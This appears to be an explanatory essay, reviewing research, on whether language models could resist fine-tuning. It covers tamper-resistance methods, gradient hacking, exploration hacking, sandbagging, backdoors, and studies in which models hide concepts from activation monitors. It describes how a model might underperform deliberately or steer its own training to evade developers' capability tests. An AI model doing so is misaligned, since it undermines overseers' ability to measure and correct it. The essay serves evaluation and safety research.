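The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the model from before the obstruction. When the developers find the second hack, they correct this copy, obstruct it and use it to replace the old version. The second obstruction takes seconds with SpecDef but hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks with TAR. With RepNoise, a new random seed can produce a defense that fails, so the developers would have to repeat their tests too. With any of these methods, they would also have to redo any training that the model received after the first obstruction. The copy needs good security, since a thief who took it would face no obstruction.

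Developers can also apply the obstruction last, after correcting and testing the model. This gives them more time to find other hacks, and it lets them run relearning tests while slow relearning is still evidence that a behavior has been removed. SpecDef suits this order because it hardly changes the model's outputs, so earlier tests of its behavior remain valid. TAR changes the weights by training, and its models complied with more harmful requests afterwards, so developers would need to retest their behavior. Applying the obstruction last doesn't help with a hack that nobody finds until after release.

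A third option is an obstruction that the developers can reverse. SpecDef already allows this, but anyone else with the weights can undo it too, even if the developers disguise the change.

*Gradient Immunity* assumes that the developer can protect the gate after release, such as by encrypting it or merging it with neighboring computations. The researchers exclude attackers who remove or bypass the gate because they expect this to require many more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If that assumption held, a developer with the original model could still train without the gate. But the experiments don't test the assumption, and it is hard to ensure that only the developer can switch off an obstruction in a file that anyone can download.

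Developers who never release a model's weights can easily remove the obstruction at any time, and outsiders can fine-tune the model only through the developers' service. But these developers also have less need for obstruction, because they can screen outsiders' training data or refuse a fine-tuning job.

None of these remedies fixes copies that people have already downloaded. The developers can publish a corrected version, but they can't make anyone install it, and companies that fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work on the new one. Such a company could have trained the second hack away itself if the obstruction weren't there. Its ordinary fine-tuning may now fail, while an attacker who understands the defense and has enough computing power can still get around it. If people will use a model for years, this is a strong reason to look for other hacks before making it hard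 to train.

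## What engineered resistance shows about gradient hacking

People deliberately created all of the obstructions described so far, by editing a model's weights or training it. In *gradient hacking*, a model would influence its own training so that the updates serve its aims. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026), there is no evidence that this has ever happened, so the post uses tamper resistance as indirect evidence. If developers with full control over a model can't make it resist fine-tuning, a model being trained may not be able to make itself resist either.

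### Origin of the idea

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer and may pursue a goal its developers did not intend. They suggested in a footnote that a model hiding such a goal would have a reason to "hack" its own gradient so that training would not change the goal. Hubinger later brought the term to wider attention in *Gradient hacking* (2019). He favored inspecting the model throughout training, because a single check at the end might come too late.

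The discussion of gradient hacking stayed mostly theoretical. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes an attempt to construct an example by hand. The attempt produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (2023) ranks gradient hacking as less likely than two other ways a model might mislead its developers, but describes its reasoning as superficial.

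Gradient hacking looks especially hard in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model on fixed examples of good answers. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the loss as a function that assigns a number to every possible setting of the weights, with the training data built in. On this view, a model can't alter the function by behaving differently, because its behavior already follows from its weights. Only the weights it has when fine-tuning starts could make a difference.

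### Exploration hacking

In reinforcement learning, the training data come from the model's own attempts. Training reinforces the attempts that score well, so it can't reinforce one the model never makes. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) use the title term for a model strategically changing what it tries in order to influence the result of training. They distinguish this from gradient hacking because it works through the data and doesn't change the optimization itself.

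Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore performance. On KernelBench, a test of writing code for GPUs, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 steps. A model trained to underperform stayed well below its original level for more than 500 steps.

SFT got past this resistance quickly. On a set of programming problems, one of the trained models passed about 20% of test cases when a trigger was present and about 65% when it was absent. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the pass rate with the trigger. But after about 100 steps of SFT on good solutions from a smaller model, the trained model did as well with the trigger as without it.

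This tested whether people could build resistant models, and nobody had trained these models to withstand SFT. Jang and colleagues call the quick recovery encouraging but expected. Still, it suggests that resistance to one kind of training doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A developer who suspects a coding model is avoiding honest solutions during reinforcement learning could supply them directly, although applying the result to reward hacking is an extrapolation.

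### The argument from tamper resistance

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers a developer who measures a model's dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to deploy it. The developer fears that the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, so they fine-tune it on questions paired with correct answers, then test it on other questions from the same source. If this training reliably brings out what the model can do, the test score is an upper limit on its capability.

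Suppose the model has acquired a goal of its own during training, wants to be deployed and expects this test. It would have to act while its original training was still going on, so that the weights at the end of that training would resist the later fine-tuning. The post argues that this should be hard:

1. Developers who build tamper resistance can set the weights, choose the data and the optimizer, and train directly for resistance.
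2. A model inside training can affect only its activations and outputs, and developers can intervene on those too.
3. The developers' results don't last, since several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo TAR.
4. A model of roughly human ability is not hugely more intelligent than the developers.

If all four hold, resisting SFT should be at least as hard for such a model as engineering that resistance is for the developers. The post draws this conclusion only for SFT, not for the many other ways of training a language model.

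Even the narrow conclusion would be useful. In a comment, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute mentions a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy) for using an untrusted model to monitor others. The safety case relies on SFT to put an upper limit on how well a model recognizes its own outputs, but it lacked an argument against gradient hacking.

### How badly the developers failed

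The evidence that developers fail no longer depends on TAR alone. Long fine-tuning also weakened all six defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested.

These results come from people who looked for settings that would break a defense. Evaluators who fine-tune a model once, with default settings, are much easier to mislead. At a low learning rate, Rosati and colleagues couldn't fully restore the knowledge in several unlearned models, even though those models hadn't been trained to resist relearning. The argument therefore holds only for evaluators who vary their settings about as widely as a determined attacker would.

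In another respect, a sandbagging model has a harder task than TAR. It has to keep the hidden capability working, or it gains nothing from being deployed. TAR was free to destroy the capability it was meant to block, and it badly damaged other capabilities, but it still failed. This makes the post's conclusion more plausible.

Hubinger's original concern was about a model preserving a goal rather than hiding a capability, though the post uses a broader definition, covering any model that chooses its outputs so that the updates suit its objectives. The closest parallel to preserving a goal is developers' attempts to make refusals survive fine-tuning. TAR did poorly at this, but AntiDote did much better. Developers' failures are therefore weaker evidence about preserving a goal than about hiding a capability.

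### Whether resistant weights exist

The post leaves open why TAR fails. Either no weights resist fine-tuning, or they exist and TAR can't find them.

SpecDef shows that weights can defeat ordinary fine-tuning, at least in a model with added layers. But it fails against someone who merges or splits those layers, so whether resistant weights exist depends on which attacks they must withstand. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that people with access to the weights can also build a harmless-looking model that behaves badly once users fine-tune it.

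SpecDef would also be a poor way to hide a capability. Fine-tuning a SpecDef model usually diverges, and evaluators who saw that would know their test had failed. They would have no reason to conclude that the model was harmless.

Nor does the existence of such weights mean that training can lead to them. Take the model whose output is c × a × x, which SpecDef changes from balanced weights to a = 1,000 and c = 0.001. Suppose instead that a and c both start at 1 and that someone trains the model by plain gradient descent on an input of 1. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, one step gives

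new a = a − learning rate × g × c

new c = c − learning rate × g × a

Squaring both and subtracting gives

new a² − new c² = (a² − c²) × (1 − (learning rate × g)²)

At the start, a² − c² is 0, and it stays 0 throughout training because the training data and the model's outputs affect only g, and no value of g changes a difference of zero. For the SpecDef weights, a² − c² is about 1,000,000, so this training can't produce them, although a person can write them directly into the file.

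This illustration doesn't prove anything about language models, which have many more weights and usually train with Adam, where the exact rule doesn't hold. But the experiments by Sakamoto and colleagues are consistent with it, because even rewarding a small network for high curvature didn't produce such weights. Ordinary training doesn't reward curvature, so it seems even less likely to produce them. This gives some support to the post's conclusion, but it comes from one small network and covers only one kind of resistance.

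### What a model might do that developers can't

The premise about options is harder to test. The post argues that wherever one draws the boundary around the part of the model that does the hacking, developers can draw the same boundary and work within it. This seems right about what each side can do. But having more options doesn't guarantee that developers will search them better, and a model might have useful information about its own workings that developers can't read. The post answers that the model is only about as capable as a person, while developers have tools such as meta-learning. This answer is reasonable for such a model, but it gets weaker as models become better at research than the people who build the defenses.

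The post raises two other caveats. Tamper-resistance methods may still be immature, so their failure may be weak evidence of what is possible. They also usually start after the main training, whereas a model could acquire a goal earlier and have more time to act on it. Filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, starts early and gives longer-lasting resistance. But that resistance comes from never having learned the material, so a sandbagging model can't benefit from it.

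Readers disagreed about how far the conclusion goes. One suggested that resisting SFT should be difficult, because SGD with suitable settings resembles Bayesian learning, in which the right counterevidence can reverse any change, and a model can't choose the evidence it will see. The reader admitted that this is some way from a proof. Another replied that SGD with momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) loses energy like a cooling material, so a model might settle into a state that training can't easily reverse. SpecDef suggests that, in practice, a change that is reversible in principle may still take far too many steps to reverse under the usual settings.

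The commenters were more worried about combinations of training methods. Exploration hacking during reinforcement learning might leave a model in a state that later SFT fails to correct, for example with a backdoor whose trigger the developers don't know. This concern is reasonable given the sleeper agents, although people installed those backdoors deliberately. The SFT experiments by Jang and colleagues are mildly reassuring, but their training examples included the trigger.

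### Telling a model to resist

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, propose a more direct test. Testers fine-tune a model on a task in two separate runs. In one of them, the prompt describes the fine-tuning and tells the model to resist it. The testers then compare three scores:

a = score before fine-tuning

b = score after fine-tuning with the instruction to resist

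c = score after fine-tuning without that instruction

They would say that the model can resist fine-tuning if b is at least as high as a but far below c. Scores of 30%, 35% and 80% for a, b and c would qualify, but 30%, 79% and 80% would not.

Balesni and colleagues stress that the second set of scores would be weak evidence that the model can't resist. The instruction may not have brought out an ability the model has. A model that sandbags other tests could also sandbag this one by learning the task as usual when told to resist.

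A positive result could mislead as well. Anthropic found that instructions present during fine-tuning change what a model learns. If the prompt asks a coding model to cheat on its tests, the model doesn't need to learn cheating to match the training examples, so it learns less of it. An instruction to resist might similarly change what fine-tuning teaches, without the model steering its training. Testers could check for this with another run whose prompt asks for wrong answers but doesn't mention training.

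Published results of this exact test are hard to find. In *Alvin Anestrand's Shortform*, Anestrand proposes a similar experiment, in which a model is told to steer its own training toward a harmless topic, and asks whether anyone has run one. One reader first thought this would only show whether a model can learn what it is told to learn, but later decided the difference didn't matter much. Given Anthropic's finding, the reader's first reaction seems worth taking seriously.

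The nearest results come from models instructed to do badly at a task, which is easier than resisting training. In *Supervised fine-tuning as a method for training-based AI control* (2025), one team told a model to give plausible but wrong answers to difficult mathematics problems, and another team fine-tuned it on correct answers. Between 10 and 100 correct examples were enough to remove almost all of the deliberate errors. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as a strong way to recover hidden capabilities from a few correct demonstrations.

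### Indirect evidence of inability

Because a null result is such weak evidence, Balesni and colleagues suggest arguing from tests of simpler abilities. They think a model is very unlikely to be able to hack its gradients before it can reason at length without writing anything down, recognize when it is under oversight, and evade probes on its activations. If a model fails tests of these abilities, developers could argue that it can't hack its gradients either.

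Recent results on probes weaken this argument. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models and found that most had coarse control over their own activations, and that models could hide a concept from four types of monitor when told to. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli and Kozierok, 2026) used stricter controls and found small but consistent effects in three of ten models, none of which learned to lower a monitor's score. Neither study measured any influence on training. But developers can no longer assume that current models lack the ability to evade probes, so they would have to rely more on models lacking the other two abilities.

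### Ordinary failures

A score after SFT can understate a model's ability even if gradient hacking is impossible. In the mathematics experiment, the model stopped giving wrong answers on purpose after fine-tuning, but the training also damaged its abilities and recovered only 50–90% of its performance. An evaluator who treated the resulting score as an upper limit would have underestimated the model.

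Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) treats ordinary failures of fine-tuning as a greater concern than gradient hacking. Fine-tuning may need more examples than the developers have, and a model may do better with its own approach than by imitating people. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations. If all the training examples derive exact solutions, fine-tuning will teach the model to do the same, and its score will be lower than it could have achieved with simulations.
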